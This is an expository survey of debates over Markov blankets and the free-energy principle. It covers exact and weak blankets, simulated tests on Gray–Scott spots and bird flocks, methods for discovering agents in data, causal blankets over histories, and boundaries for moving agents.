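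Even a one-way circle generally has no exact blanket once coupling is stronger, unless its four influences are equally strong. For example, if the active state has no effect on the outside and the other three influences have a strength of 1, the internal and external states have a partial correlation of −0.03. Aguilera and colleagues concluded that the assumptions hold only in a very narrow range of parameters. They also concluded that the stricter version, which excludes solenoidal coupling between all four kinds of state, requires symmetric exchange between agent and environment. They consider such symmetry unusual for living things, which treat inside and outside differently.

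Several replies appeared in 2022. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, mainly disputed how the critics had treated surprisal and free energy. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, said the derivations were largely correct but not fatal to the principle, and proposed restating it in terms of whole paths through time instead of momentary states.

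Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, worked out exactly when the disputed step is valid. If e receives no direct influence from m in a linear system, with one internal and one external variable, the blanket exists if and only if

$$\sum_{i \neq e} Q_{ei}H_{im} = 0$$

In the three-variable system where m and e push b, the only non-zero term is Q_eb H_bm = 1/6, so the condition fails. For Friston's general form, the sum reduces to a single product, Q_es H_sm. Heins and Da Costa extended the analysis to nonlinear systems, where solenoidal coupling can vary from state to state. For these systems they also had to assume locality, meaning that the solenoidal coupling between two variables depends only on those two.

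They agreed with Aguilera and colleagues that sparse coupling has no straightforward connection to blankets, but they expected large systems to be more favourable to blankets. If each variable is solenoidally coupled to only a few others and statistically tied to only a few, most terms of the sum are zero because the non-zero entries in the two lists rarely coincide.

This argument has two weaknesses. It assumes that H is sparse, which already means that most pairs of variables are conditionally independent. It also concerns one pair at a time, whereas an exact blanket needs every internal–external pair to pass. Suppose that each of 1,000 variables has four solenoidal partners and four statistical ones, chosen at random. A given pair then passes with a probability of about 98.4 per cent. With 100 internal and 100 external variables, about 160 of the 10,000 pairs would fail. In a real cell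 the partners would be neighbours in space, so the failures might be confined to places where the blanket is thin. The argument therefore depends more on locality in space than on the size of the system.

### Tests away from equilibrium

Supporters had also suggested that blankets might be easier to find in nonlinear systems far from equilibrium. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) tested two such systems in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*. Each had six variables and no direct influence between inside and outside.

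The first consisted of two coupled Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations with chaotic behaviour. *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets* (2021) had found a blanket in this example after approximating its steady-state density by a Gaussian. Aguilera and colleagues instead estimated the conditional mutual information directly from ten million simulated trajectories, and found that inside and outside remained dependent given the blanket. Their histogram had 25⁶ (about 244 million) cells, so sampling error alone could have produced some apparent dependence, but the same estimate for two uncoupled Lorenz systems was close to zero. The Gaussian approximation had discarded the dependence, much as a table of correlations does for the parity system. Aguilera and colleagues note that the earlier paper claimed a blanket only for the approximation.

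The other test used a network of six two-valued units that influence each other. The network is small enough to calculate its distribution exactly, so there is no sampling error. With symmetric, equal couplings, the network reached equilibrium and the blanket was exact. With random, asymmetric couplings, across 10,000 random configurations at each setting, the dependence between inside and outside tended to increase with the network's distance from equilibrium. This was especially noticeable near a transition between order and disorder.

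These results count against the idea that nonlinearity or distance from equilibrium makes blankets common. They don't settle whether blankets are common in large systems, and Aguilera and colleagues call it speculation that more variables would restore the blanket.

### Weak blankets in large systems

In *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, Sakthivadivel (2022) accepted that exact blankets are too strict a requirement for most physical systems, and proposed a weaker kind. Its *blanket index* adds up the sums from Heins and Da Costa's condition over all internal–external pairs. A weak blanket requires this index to be small instead of zero.

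Sakthivadivel's argument relies partly on differences in timescale. A cell constantly exchanges molecules with its surroundings, but quantities such as its size change far more slowly. A researcher who measures only the slow quantities may find them nearly independent of the outside given the membrane, because the fast exchanges average out. Sakthivadivel concludes that, among systems with an initial degree of sparsity and several timescales, the probability that a sufficient condition for a weak blanket holds approaches one as the number of variables grows. Exceptions include large systems whose parts mix strongly or have long-range correlations.

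The proof shows that the index becomes small relative to the largest value it could have. Suppose that every entry of Q and H is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. For one pair of variables, a sum of 100 products is typically about 7 out of a possible 100, and a sum of 10,000 products is about 67 out of a possible 10,000. The sum grows tenfold even though its ratio to the maximum falls tenfold. A vanishing ratio therefore does not show that the dependence between inside and outside vanishes, unless the individual entries also shrink as the system grows.

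Sakthivadivel also sketches an informal argument that any two distinguishable systems must have a blanket between them, since otherwise they would mix and have the same statistics. If this argument is taken literally, the three-variable system is a counterexample. Doubling the noise in e would give m and e different variances, but b would still not separate them.

Weak blankets are probably more realistic for biology, but they bring back the question of where a system's boundary lies. A system may have no boundary if the threshold is strict and many if it is loose.

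### Who draws the partition?

Bruineberg and colleagues call the blanket in a statistician's model a *Pearl blanket* and the supposed physical boundary a *Friston blanket*. The two differ in the three-variable system. Only b is directly coupled to m, so b is the physical interface. But the Markov boundary of m in the steady-state density is the pair {b, e}, because e still carries information about m when b is known. A search of the data would therefore include e, the outside world, in the boundary.

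Another objection is that the theorist chooses the partition in advance. Raja and colleagues (2021) call this "the Markov blanket trick", arguing that the free-energy principle seems general because the blanket formalism is applied to every domain. If a modeller first recognises an animal and then labels its skin and muscles as a blanket, the labels are no evidence that the animal was identified mathematically.

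Supporters partly agree with that description. In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023) say that the principle starts from a stipulated definition of a thing and describes how systems that fit it behave, if the partition exists. They do not treat it as a metaphysical claim about what things are. Some defenders add that we should not expect a general theory of agents to give a single boundary, and that the extra assumptions needed to choose one need not be arbitrary. That is a reasonable defence of the principle as a modelling tool, but it does not provide a method for finding boundaries in a table of unlabelled columns.

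The definition can be turned into a procedure. *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets* takes a set of internal states, calls its Markov boundary the active states, and then looks for the boundary of the internal and active states together, but a researcher still has to choose the internal states. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) replaces that choice with a model fitted to data, and allows blankets to move. The number of possible blankets grows combinatorially with the number of components, so the method does not search them all. It assumes that a few hidden variables with a blanket structure drive everything observed, and then infers which part of that structure each component belongs to. This finds groupings that nobody specified in advance, but because the model assumes that a blanket exists, a good fit is some evidence for one only if models without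 a blanket fit worse.

### The three test systems

The theory is about continuous noisy flows, but the conditional independence it requires can be checked in any distribution. In the parity system, the lamp S and the button E are independent at any one moment, so the steady-state density does not show that pressing the button changes the lamp. The empty set therefore counts as a blanket between them. If the definition relies on the density alone, it is wrong here, because it accepts a perfect boundary between two things in direct contact.

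Adding the lamp's next state S' reverses the result. Any two of the three columns share a full bit once the third is known, so these columns have no blanket partition. A Gaussian approximation would miss this and accept every partition, because the covariances are all zero. That error would be in the test, not in the definition.

In the copy system, each of the three columns separates the other two, so the definition allows several boundaries. The pilot light can be the boundary between the lamp and its future, or the lamp can be the boundary between its future and the pilot light. The system also lacks a unique steady state, because a lit lamp stays lit and an unlit lamp stays unlit. The Gaussian test cannot be applied, because the covariance matrix of exact copies has no inverse.

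The definition does better on the regulator system. At g = 1, cancellation makes the disturbance D and the regulated variable V independent, but they have a partial correlation of 0.58 given the action A. The other two pairs are also dependent given the remaining variable, so no partition of the three columns satisfies the definition. This is the right result, because all three variables are directly connected. At g = −1, however, where the heating reinforces the weather, cancellation makes D and A independent given V. The room's temperature then appears to separate the weather from a heater that responds directly to the weather.

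Suppose the table also records M, the error in the controller's response. Then D can be the sensory state, A the active state, M the internal state and V the external state. This partition is correct at every gain, since D and A together determine M. But D and M together also determine A, so the density equally allows a partition with A inside and M in the boundary. The sparse coupling condition rules out this second partition, because the action influences the room directly. To apply that condition, a researcher has to know the direction of influence between A and V, which the steady-state density does not contain.

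## Searches and tests for blankets in simulated systems

In a simulation, an investigator knows every influence and can record every variable, so missing measurements cannot explain why a blanket is not found. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* used a simulated soup of particles to illustrate how short-range coupling might produce a blanket around something like a virus or a small bacterium. Pearson's *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (2026) tested the idea on another lifelike simulation, in which chemical spots grow, divide and die.

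### Self-replicating spots

The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals on a flat surface. A substrate with concentration u flows in everywhere, and an activator with concentration v converts the substrate into more activator:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = F(1-u) - uv^2 + D_u \nabla^2 u, \qquad \frac{\partial v}{\partial t} = uv^2 - (F+k)v + D_v \nabla^2 v$$

The ∇² terms spread each chemical by diffusion, uv² is the reaction, F is the feeding rate, and the activator decays at the rate F + k. At Pearson's settings, the activator gathers into round spots that use up the substrate near them, split in two as they grow, and die if they are too crowded. The equations don't mention spots, so Pearson first had to pick them out of each frame:

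1. A threshold on v divides the frame into spots and background.
2. Each local peak of v within the spot area marks a core, as long as the peaks are at least 24 pixels apart.
3. A standard image-processing method, the watershed, grows a region from each core and draws a line where two regions meet.
4. Touching regions merge if circles of the same area would overlap, because the watershed sometimes cuts one spot in two.

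A typical spot has a radius of about 21 pixels, on a surface 1,024 pixels wide. Its internal state I is the average of v in its core, and its external state E is the average of v in a ring 24 pixels wide just outside its edge.

The candidate blanket was the flux, the net flow of each chemical across a spot's edge. Places in this model influence each other only by diffusion, so a spot and its surroundings can interact only across that edge. The two flows also resemble sensory and active states, since substrate flowed in and activator flowed out in all of about 96,000 observations. Pearson gives this resemblance little weight, because a spot is by definition high in activator and low in substrate, so diffusion almost has to carry substrate in and activator out.

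### What happens when the flux is known

In one long run, I and E had a correlation of −0.24, so spots with more activator in the core tended to have less around them. Adjusting for the flux weakened the correlation to −0.19. This reduced the shared variance (the square of the correlation) by 38 per cent, whereas adjusting for a blanket should have removed nearly all of it. The reduction was 38 to 40 per cent in three batches of shorter runs, 2,500 runs in all.

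A correlation measures only linear dependence, so Pearson also estimated the mutual information. The estimates are in nats, a unit equal to 1.44 bits.

| What is already known | Dependence of I and E (nats) | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 | 0.108 |
| Flux of both chemicals | 0.130 | 0.188 |
| Concentrations at the edge | 0.061 | 0.088 |

Conditioning on the flux raised the dependence by 73 per cent. The linear test had missed most of this dependence, since two Gaussian variables with a correlation of −0.19 share only 0.018 nats of mutual information.

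Pearson explains this by treating the flux as a collider. Chemicals diffuse from high to low concentration, so the flux depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides of the edge. If the concentration is 3 units higher inside than outside, and the inside concentration is 5, the outside concentration must be 2. Conditioning on the flux can therefore make the two concentrations dependent even if they were independent before.

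This also casts doubt on the 38 per cent. Holding the difference between two quantities fixed makes them rise and fall together, which would offset some of the negative correlation between I and E. Suppose that I and E have equal variance, and that the flux is I − E plus unrelated noise that makes up nine-tenths of the flux's variance. In a linear model, adjusting for this flux would change a correlation of −0.24 to −0.19, the same change as in the simulation, even though the flux transmits nothing between the two sides.

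To test the collider explanation, Pearson used the concentrations at the edge instead of the flux. This lowered the dependence by about a fifth, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Both sides influence these concentrations too, so they are partly a collider, like the blanket state b in the earlier three-variable system. Pearson kept the flux as the main candidate, because switching to whichever variable performed best would have meant fitting the boundary to the results.

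### Checks on the result

The rise in dependence does not seem to come from the statistical method. Pearson tried the method on 48 artificial datasets in which the flux separated I from E, and a test at the 5 per cent level gave a false positive about 6 per cent of the time. In the spot data, the dependence given the flux was 21 to 32 standard deviations above the level produced by shuffling E among spots with similar fluxes.

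Pearson also looked for less interesting explanations of the remaining linear correlation of −0.19. Adjusting for the number of neighbours strengthened it to −0.23, and comparing each spot only with its own lifetime average strengthened it to −0.26. The correlation was −0.10 among the youngest third of spots and about four times as strong in older ones, so the dependence builds up during a spot's life.

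The size of the effect depends partly on how the spots are outlined. With a simple threshold instead of the watershed, the correlation given the flux was −0.26 when Pearson left out touching spots, but −0.07 when he separated and included them. The nonlinear results were more consistent, and knowing the flux raised the dependence from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. For the separated spots alone, however, knowing the flux lowered the dependence from 0.039 to 0.017 nats.

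### A boundary larger than the spot

Pearson then widened the boundary to include a band of the surrounding surface, summarised by three averages of each chemical, and measured the dependence between I and a ring beyond the band. For comparison, Pearson did the same for disks of matching size in the gaps between spots.

| Width of the band (pixels) | 0 (flux only) | 8 | 16 | 24 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
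| Spots (nats) | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Disks without a spot (nats) | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.006 |

The negative values are estimation errors. With a band 24 pixels wide, slightly more than one spot radius, the dependence almost disappears. By this test, a spot has a blanket, but the band covers about 3.6 times the spot's area.

The disks also have blankets, though thinner ones. Pearson concludes that the separation comes from short-range diffusion and is not specific to organisms. Defining an organism as anything with such a blanket would therefore be wrong, because the definition would include an empty patch of surface.

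Pearson cautions that I and E are coarse summaries, so these tests can't rule out that some division of the full system would produce a blanket. The tests still support the negative result for the flux. By the data processing inequality, averaging cannot create dependence, so if the two averages are dependent given the flux, the full contents of the core and the ring are too. This assumes that the outlines don't depend on the values being averaged, which Pearson calls reasonable but unverified. A more detailed record of the edge might still work better than the total flux. The inequality also doesn't support the positive result for the band, because two averages can be independent when the full patterns are not.

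The tests also cover only single moments and one setting of one model, and they use equations without noise, whereas the free-energy definition assumes noise.

### Models with an exact interface

A poor choice of boundary might explain the result for the flux, but not the results for the two six-variable models of Aguilera and colleagues. In those models, the blanket consists of the variables that connect the inside to the outside, with no averaging. For example, their two Lorenz systems are linked only through one variable in each, yet those two variables do not separate inside from outside.

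In their network of two-valued units, the blanket is exact when the influences are symmetric. The probability of a state is then a product of two factors, one involving only the inside and the blanket and the other only the blanket and the outside, so the inside and outside are independent given the blanket's state. With asymmetric influences, the probability generally doesn't factor this way. The dependence that remains between the inside and outside, given the blanket, tended to grow with the network's entropy production, a measure of distance from equilibrium that is zero if a film of the network would look statistically the same played backwards.

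The thin boundaries also failed on Pearson's surface, which has about 2.1 million variables and only short-range coupling. It is much closer than these small models to the large systems that supporters have in mind.

### A blanket around a flock

Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025), in *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, searched for a boundary instead of choosing one beforehand. They simulated 100 birds on a grid, each facing one of four directions and tending to match its eight neighbours. Their procedure for finding a flock has four steps:

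1. Count how often each pair of birds faces the same way during a period of time.
2. Treat the counts as the strengths of links in a network, and calculate its Fiedler vector. This gives each bird a number, with strongly linked birds getting similar numbers.
3. Label the birds with clearly positive numbers internal and those with clearly negative numbers external.
4. Label the birds with numbers near zero, typically the nearest 10 to 20 per cent, as the blanket. Each of these is sensory or active depending on which side it is more strongly linked to.

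Maisto and colleagues define a blanket by conditional independence, but their procedure does not test for it. It would put 10 to 20 of the 100 birds in the blanket even if conditioning on those birds did not make any of the others independent of each other.

The Fiedler vector method can also mistake a collider for a blanket. Suppose that birds X and Y each turn left or right independently, and that bird Z copies one of them at random. Z matches each of them 75 per cent of the time, and they match each other 50 per cent of the time. The Fiedler vector gives X and Y opposite numbers and gives Z zero, so the method labels Z the blanket. But X and Y share information only once Z is known (0.123 bits). The study therefore shows that groups of aligned birds form, but not that a blanket surrounds them.

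In the same study, a predator appeared at a random place early in each run and again later, when a large flock had formed. Maisto and colleagues divided the grid into quarters and measured how much information the birds' states carried about which quarter the predator was in. Across 1,000 runs and all 4,950 pairs, single birds carried no detectable information, but pairs did after the second attack. This information was all synergistic, because neither bird in a pair carried any alone. If the predator's position were another column in the table, a search that compared columns in pairs would find it unrelated to every bird.

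### Unsupervised Agent Discovery

Gunnar Zarncke's Unsupervised Agent Discovery also begins with pairs of columns, but it adds a test for a blanket. Foresight Institute's *Gunnar Zarncke*, a profile page, lists it as a 2026 project to find agents in complex systems "without assuming them in advance". An early version of the program takes a time series of unlabelled columns and works as follows:

1. It filters the columns by how active they are.
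2. It calculates the mutual information between every pair of columns and uses the results to sort the columns into N clusters.
3. It tests each cluster for a blanket. Given the cluster's present state, its next internal state should be independent of the next state of everything outside, up to a tolerance ε.
4. If the test fails, it reduces N and returns to step 2.
5. When the test succeeds, it labels each column in a cluster as sensory, active or internal.

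Zarncke tried the program on simulated agents, simple machines in a shared environment. Agents that interacted or shared resources soon merged into one. Zarncke considers this reasonable because such agents lack the independence a strict blanket requires.

The procedure also favours merging, since every failed test reduces the number of clusters. A single cluster containing every column passes automatically because nothing is outside it. The number of agents found therefore depends on the tolerance ε. A strict tolerance merges agents that interact, while a loose one may split a single agent into parts.

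Separate solar panels that all responded to sunlight in the same way were also identified as one agent, and they passed the blanket test. Their columns in the data table are duplicates, like those for the lamp and the pilot light in the copy system. Recording one panel several times would produce the same table, so the data are consistent with several answers in this case.

Parity data cause a different problem. Suppose the table covers two lamps, S₁ and S₂, with their push buttons, E₁ and E₂, and that people press each button at random half the time. The right clusters are {S₁, E₁} and {S₂, E₂}. But the mutual information is zero for all six pairs of columns, even when we compare each column with the previous row of another. There are seven ways to split four columns into two clusters, and these values give step 2 no basis for choosing among them. With real data, random errors in the estimates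 would determine the clusters.

The blanket test does not correct the mistake. Suppose step 2 puts both lamps in one cluster and both buttons in the other. Each lamp's next state depends on its button's present state, while each button's next state depends on a new decision about whether to press it. The lamps' next states are therefore independent of the buttons' next states given the lamps' present states, and the wrong clusters pass even if ε is zero. The other six splits also pass, because no two columns have next states that depend on the same present column, so the program would accept whichever split it tried first.

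A better test would measure the dependence between the lamps' next states and the buttons' present states, given the lamps' present states. It would find 2 bits and reject the wrong clusters, but the program would still need a way to find the right ones. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) describes a search that tests each column given every set of up to k others. With k = 1, this search could connect a lamp to its button, but it looks for the blanket of a chosen column and does not sort columns into agents.

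### Fitting a model that contains a blanket

Beck and Ramstead's program in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* fits a model with hidden variables instead of testing candidate clusters. The hidden variables form three small groups: s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the object. These change from one step to the next according to

$$\begin{pmatrix} s' \\ b' \\ z' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} A_{ss} & A_{sb} & 0 \\ A_{bs} & A_{bb} & A_{bz} \\ 0 & A_{zb} & A_{zz} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} s \\ b \\ z \end{pmatrix} + \text{noise}$$

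The two zeros prevent the object and the environment from influencing each other directly. Every observed element, such as a ball or a point on a fuse, has a label for the group that produces its measurements. Labels can change over time, but an element cannot go from object to environment without first being part of the boundary.

The program alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the hidden variables until the results settle. Different runs can give different answers, so Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each dataset and kept the result with the best score. The score rewards a good fit and penalises complexity.

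Possati (2026) points out in *Design, Cups, and Blankets* that the program returns whichever blanket the data support most strongly. Possati's extension, intended for designing products, also penalises boundaries that would not serve a chosen purpose. If the data are completely uninformative, the purpose alone determines the type of boundary.

The version of the program that Beck and Ramstead tested assumes that the hidden variables follow linear rules, so it treats nonlinear effects, such as an XOR rule linking a lamp to its button, as noise. It also assumes that the labels change independently of the hidden variables, and the labels soon become uninformative without new data. Beck and Ramstead say that the program can divide systems sensibly but is not reliable for prediction.

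The program's "objects" aren't always things in the usual sense. In one test, a single point moved chaotically between two regions. The program labelled it "object" in the left region, "environment" in the right one and "boundary" as it crossed between them. In a test on a simulated cell, Beck and Ramstead allowed up to eleven objects and the program found five. Two of these were the same membrane at different stages, and two were the nucleus before and after it tightened.

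Since every element has a blanket at every moment, Beck and Ramstead prefer the division that gives the simplest description of the whole system. They don't claim that the resulting objects have any deeper significance.

This preference did not always lead to one answer. In a simulation of Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass momentum to one another, different runs produced two common divisions. In one, a moving ball on the left was labelled the environment, a moving ball on the right the object, and the resting balls between them the boundary. In the other, more common division, the moving balls were the object and the resting balls were the environment. The boundary consisted of balls that moved fast for an instant during a collision, so most of the time no ball belonged to it.

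## Boundaries defined by histories, and agents that move

The blanket partition compares variables at a single moment, so it doesn't handle well what an agent does over time, such as remembering, learning and moving. Suppose someone tosses a coin onto a table every hour. A robot films the result, stores it in memory, and then turns its camera to a blank wall. Half an hour later, the memory and the coin share 1 bit of information, but the camera's current image has no information about either. The camera's present state therefore doesn't separate the memory from the coin, although all the information in the memory came through the camera.

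In general, if internal states m and external states e are independent given the sensory states s and active states a, then

$$I(m;e) \le I(m;s,a)$$

An agent with such a blanket can hold no more information about its surroundings than about the present state of its blanket. This limit rules out old memories that neither come from a present sensation nor cause a present action. In *Causal blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) credit Nathaniel Virgo with first noticing this problem.

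Parr, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Memory and Markov Blankets*, reply that the independence holds only at steady state, when the system's state no longer depends on where it started. They calculated how a three-variable Gaussian system settles from a known starting point. For a while, inside and outside were dependent even given the present blanket, and they treat this temporary dependence as memory. But it exists only for an observer who knows the starting point. In a table of moments from a long run, the inequality still applies, and the robot's memory still violates it.

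*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) suggests treating learning as a slow change in the steady state. Fast variables, such as neural firing, settle while slow ones, such as the connections between neurons, stay almost fixed. Over longer periods the slow variables change and can accumulate information. This works as long as the blanket condition is not applied to the slow variables, because the same limit applies to them if they count as internal states over the whole run.

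### Blankets made of histories

Another solution is to condition on the full history of the senses and actuators. The robot's camera recorded the coin, so given the camera's history, the memory adds no information about the coin. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, argue that we rarely have reason to expect independence given only the present sensory and active states, but that independence given their history follows from mild assumptions.

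Beck and Ramstead use the same idea in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. If we know the boundary's whole path, they argue, we can treat it as a known force driving two separate systems. They derive the independence of inside and outside given this path from the absence of direct influence between them, but this isn't quite enough. In the earlier three-variable system, m and e both influence the blanket state b, so conditioning on b's history can still make them dependent. Their partial correlation is −0.14 given b's present value, −0.15 given its complete past, and −0.27 given both its past and future. Independence holds if the noise terms are independent, the two sides start out independent, and each blanket variable receives direct influence from only one side, as in the standard division into sensory and active states.

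Histories also need far more data. Ten steps of one two-valued sensor and one two-valued actuator have 1,048,576 possible combinations.

### The smallest useful summary

Causal blankets keep only the part of the history that matters for prediction. Suppose we have already split a system into two parts, X and Y. Let X' and Y' be their next states, and let an arrow over a letter mean everything up to and including the present. The construction has three steps:

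1. For each possible past of X, list the probabilities of Y' under every possible past of Y.
2. Put two pasts of X in the same group if their lists are identical:

$$\overleftarrow{x}_1 \sim \overleftarrow{x}_2 \iff P(y' \mid \overleftarrow{x}_1,\overleftarrow{y}) = P(y' \mid \overleftarrow{x}_2,\overleftarrow{y}) \ \text{ for all } \overleftarrow{y}, y'$$

3. Call the group that X's past belongs to the active variable A. Then exchange X and Y to get the sensory variable S.

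A is the smallest summary of X's past that is as useful as the whole past for predicting Y. It loses no predictive information, because it merges only pasts that give the same predictions. Any coarser summary would lose some, because it would merge pasts that give different predictions. Rosas and colleagues conclude that every two-part process has a causal blanket, the pair {S, A}, and that it is unique apart from the names of the groups. This holds even if the process has no steady state and its future depends on its distant past. Biehl and Polani (2017) had used the same grouping for present states instead of whole pasts in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*.

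Since any split has a causal blanket, including one through the middle of a rock, having one cannot be what makes something an agent. Rosas and colleagues therefore ask how well the blanket accounts for the way the two parts evolve together. They start from integrated information, which here measures how far the system is from two processes that each depend only on their own past. It splits into three terms:

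$$\underbrace{I(X';Y' \mid \overleftarrow{X},\overleftarrow{Y})}_{\text{escapes the blanket}} + \underbrace{I(A;Y' \mid \overleftarrow{Y}) + I(S;X' \mid \overleftarrow{X})}_{\text{passes through the blanket}}$$

If the first term is always zero, the histories of X and Y are independent given the history of the blanket, and a loop of perception and action describes the system perfectly. If the term is large, the blanket still exists but describes the system poorly.

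### Causal blankets on the test systems

In the parity system, let X be the lamp and Y its button, which people press at random half the time. The lamp has no effect on later presses, so all its pasts fall into one group and the active variable is empty. Two pasts of the button give the same predictions for the lamp exactly when they have the same present press, so the sensory variable is that press, which carries 1 bit about the lamp's next state given the lamp's own past. The construction finds the synergy that Grow-Shrink missed because it always conditions on the past of the part it is predicting.

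*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) describes a kind of parity that does escape. In a version with two lamps, both take new random states at every step, but whether they match stays the same nine times in ten. Each lamp on its own is equally likely to be on or off whatever happened before, so both halves of the blanket are empty. Yet if the lamps match now and one is lit at the next step, the other is probably lit too. Given the past, their next states share 0.531 bits of information, and none of it passes through the blanket.

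For the copy system, let X be the lamp and Y its pilot light. For the regulator at g = 1, let X be the heater's action and Y the weather and the room. Suppose each row of the table has a fresh draw of the weather, the heater responds to it within the same row, and the room responds one row later.

| System | Sensory variable | Active variable | Bits through the blanket | Bits that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
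| Lamp and button | Present press | None | 1 | 0 |
| Two lamps that tend to keep matching | None | None | 0 | 0.531 |
| Lamp and pilot light | None | None | 0 | 0 |
| Heater, weather and room | None | Present action | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The escaping half bit in the regulator comes from the heater's response to the weather, not from synergy. The heater responds too quickly for the table to show the weather and the response in sequence. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that slow sampling can inflate this term. The cancellation itself does no harm, because the action's influence is clear once we know the weather.

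In the pilot light example, each column's past fully predicts its own future, so no information escapes and the method treats the lamp and the light as two separate processes, although one drives the other. A low score for escaping information therefore doesn't show that a split is good. Rosas and colleagues warn that "causal" here means only "predictive" unless the table contains every relevant variable.

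Determinism can also make the blanket ambiguous. Suppose a heater uses setting 1 only by day, setting 2 only at night, and setting 3 at both times. Settings 1 and 3 have different effects by day, so they must be in different groups. Setting 2 can share a group with setting 3, which has the same effect at night, or with setting 1, which never occurs at night. Both groupings predict equally well and neither is smaller. The uniqueness theorem avoids this problem by assuming that all the conditional probabilities are well defined.

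*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of states needed for prediction can depend on which action sequences occur. In its example, one action resets a hidden bit to a fair coin flip, another waits and leaves the bit unchanged, and each step gives a noisy reading of the bit. Predicting the readings under every possible sequence of actions takes infinitely many states, because each new reading can refine the estimate of the bit. But when a controller with three memory states chooses the actions and never waits more than twice before resetting, the resulting process has finitely many states. A summary learned from watching this controller would describe the environment only under the action sequences the controller produces.

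### Can a blanket follow a moving agent?

All these constructions take as given which variables belong to which side. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski published an argument, credited to Sam Eisenstat, that no fixed choice can work for an agent that moves. Suppose each variable describes a small region of space at one moment, and a grasshopper hops left or right depending on what it sees. A set of variables that covers only the left landing place misses the grasshopper whenever it hops right. Adding the right landing place means the set always includes a patch of empty grass. After twenty hops the grasshopper is at just one of 21 possible landing places. A fixed set can follow an agent only if the agent's path is certain in advance.

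Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, had made a similar objection using the Game of Life, in which patterns called gliders move across a grid of cells. Methods that identify objects separately at each time step must then match them across steps, and when two gliders collide, it may be unclear which one survived. Biehl includes Friston's 2013 blanket method among these. Biehl instead treats an entity as a particular pattern of values at particular places and times, so that a glider's whole track is one object.

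Biehl and Polani define action for such patterns. A pattern acts at a given moment if another possible pattern occupies the same cells in the same surroundings but continues differently. The two may differ in the values of their next cells or in which cells they occupy next, and a hop is an action of the second kind. The definition requires a list of entities, so it doesn't find agents by itself. It would also count random events as actions, and Biehl and Polani rely on the choice of entities to prevent this.

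John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied to Demski in the discussion of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* that the objection applies to blankets made of nodes in a causal graph, but that a blanket can be any random variable that makes inside and outside independent. "The temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the grasshopper is" is such a variable, even though it depends on different regions at different times. Wentworth did not claim to fully explain how to handle the "wherever". Demski withdrew the claim, accepting that he had needlessly assumed that a blanket must fit neatly into a causal model.

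The reply shows that a moving agent can have a blanket, but it doesn't show how to find one. Beck and Ramstead's program can follow moving objects, but its labels change independently of the hidden variables, so it cannot represent a grasshopper that hops because of what it sees.

### The cost of constructed variables

Demski also pointed out that a blanket unconnected to a causal graph may lose the distinction between inputs and outputs. Another problem is the number of candidates. Twenty two-valued columns have about a million subsets, but the number of two-valued variables that can be built from them has more than 315,000 digits. Many of these variables are useless as boundaries, like the earlier log of a robot's internal state.

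Constructed variables can also create synergy. Let L and R indicate whether the left and right landing places are warm, and let G indicate which place the grasshopper is in, where all three are independent fair bits. The variable "warmth at the grasshopper" equals L or R depending on G. G alone provides no information about this variable, but it adds half a bit once L and R are known. Any variable that follows an agent in this way depends jointly on the agent's position and on conditions at the places it might be.

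Recoding can hide synergy just as easily. If we replace the lamp's button column with "the state the lamp is about to take", that column perfectly predicts the next state and the synergy is gone. If we describe the two matching lamps by the state of one lamp and whether they match, the 0.531 escaping bits disappear, because matching now predicts later matching. Recoding can also create synergy. Suppose a lamp keeps its state, and we toss an unrelated coin and record only the coin and whether it agrees with the lamp. Neither column alone predicts the lamp's state, but together they determine it. *Reconciling emergences* accepts that emergence is always relative to a chosen division into parts. So when we look for agents in a table, the synergy we find may come from how somebody chose to describe the system.

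### Measuring leaks

Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) allows constructed variables and drops the demand for perfect separation. It describes the world by four features: the viscera V, which are the inside of a living system; an active boundary A; a passive boundary P; and the environment E. Together they must account for everything without counting anything twice, but they need not correspond to separate regions of space. Two quantities measure the leaks at each step:

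$$\text{infiltration} = I(V',A';E \mid V,A,P), \qquad \text{exfiltration} = I(P',E';V \mid A,P,E)$$

One then combines the steps by taking an average or a maximum. Infiltration is influence that reaches the inside without passing through the senses, as when a virus enters the body unnoticed. Exfiltration is influence that gets out without passing through actions, as when somebody reads a person's brain waves. The robot's memory of the coin is not a leak, because the memory is already part of V and the coin has no further effect on it.

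Critch also requires the system to make decisions that maintain its boundary. A decision rule predicts the next viscera and actions from V, A and P alone, so it can be exact only if infiltration is zero. Critch expects every real system to leak somewhat, which makes a boundary a matter of degree.

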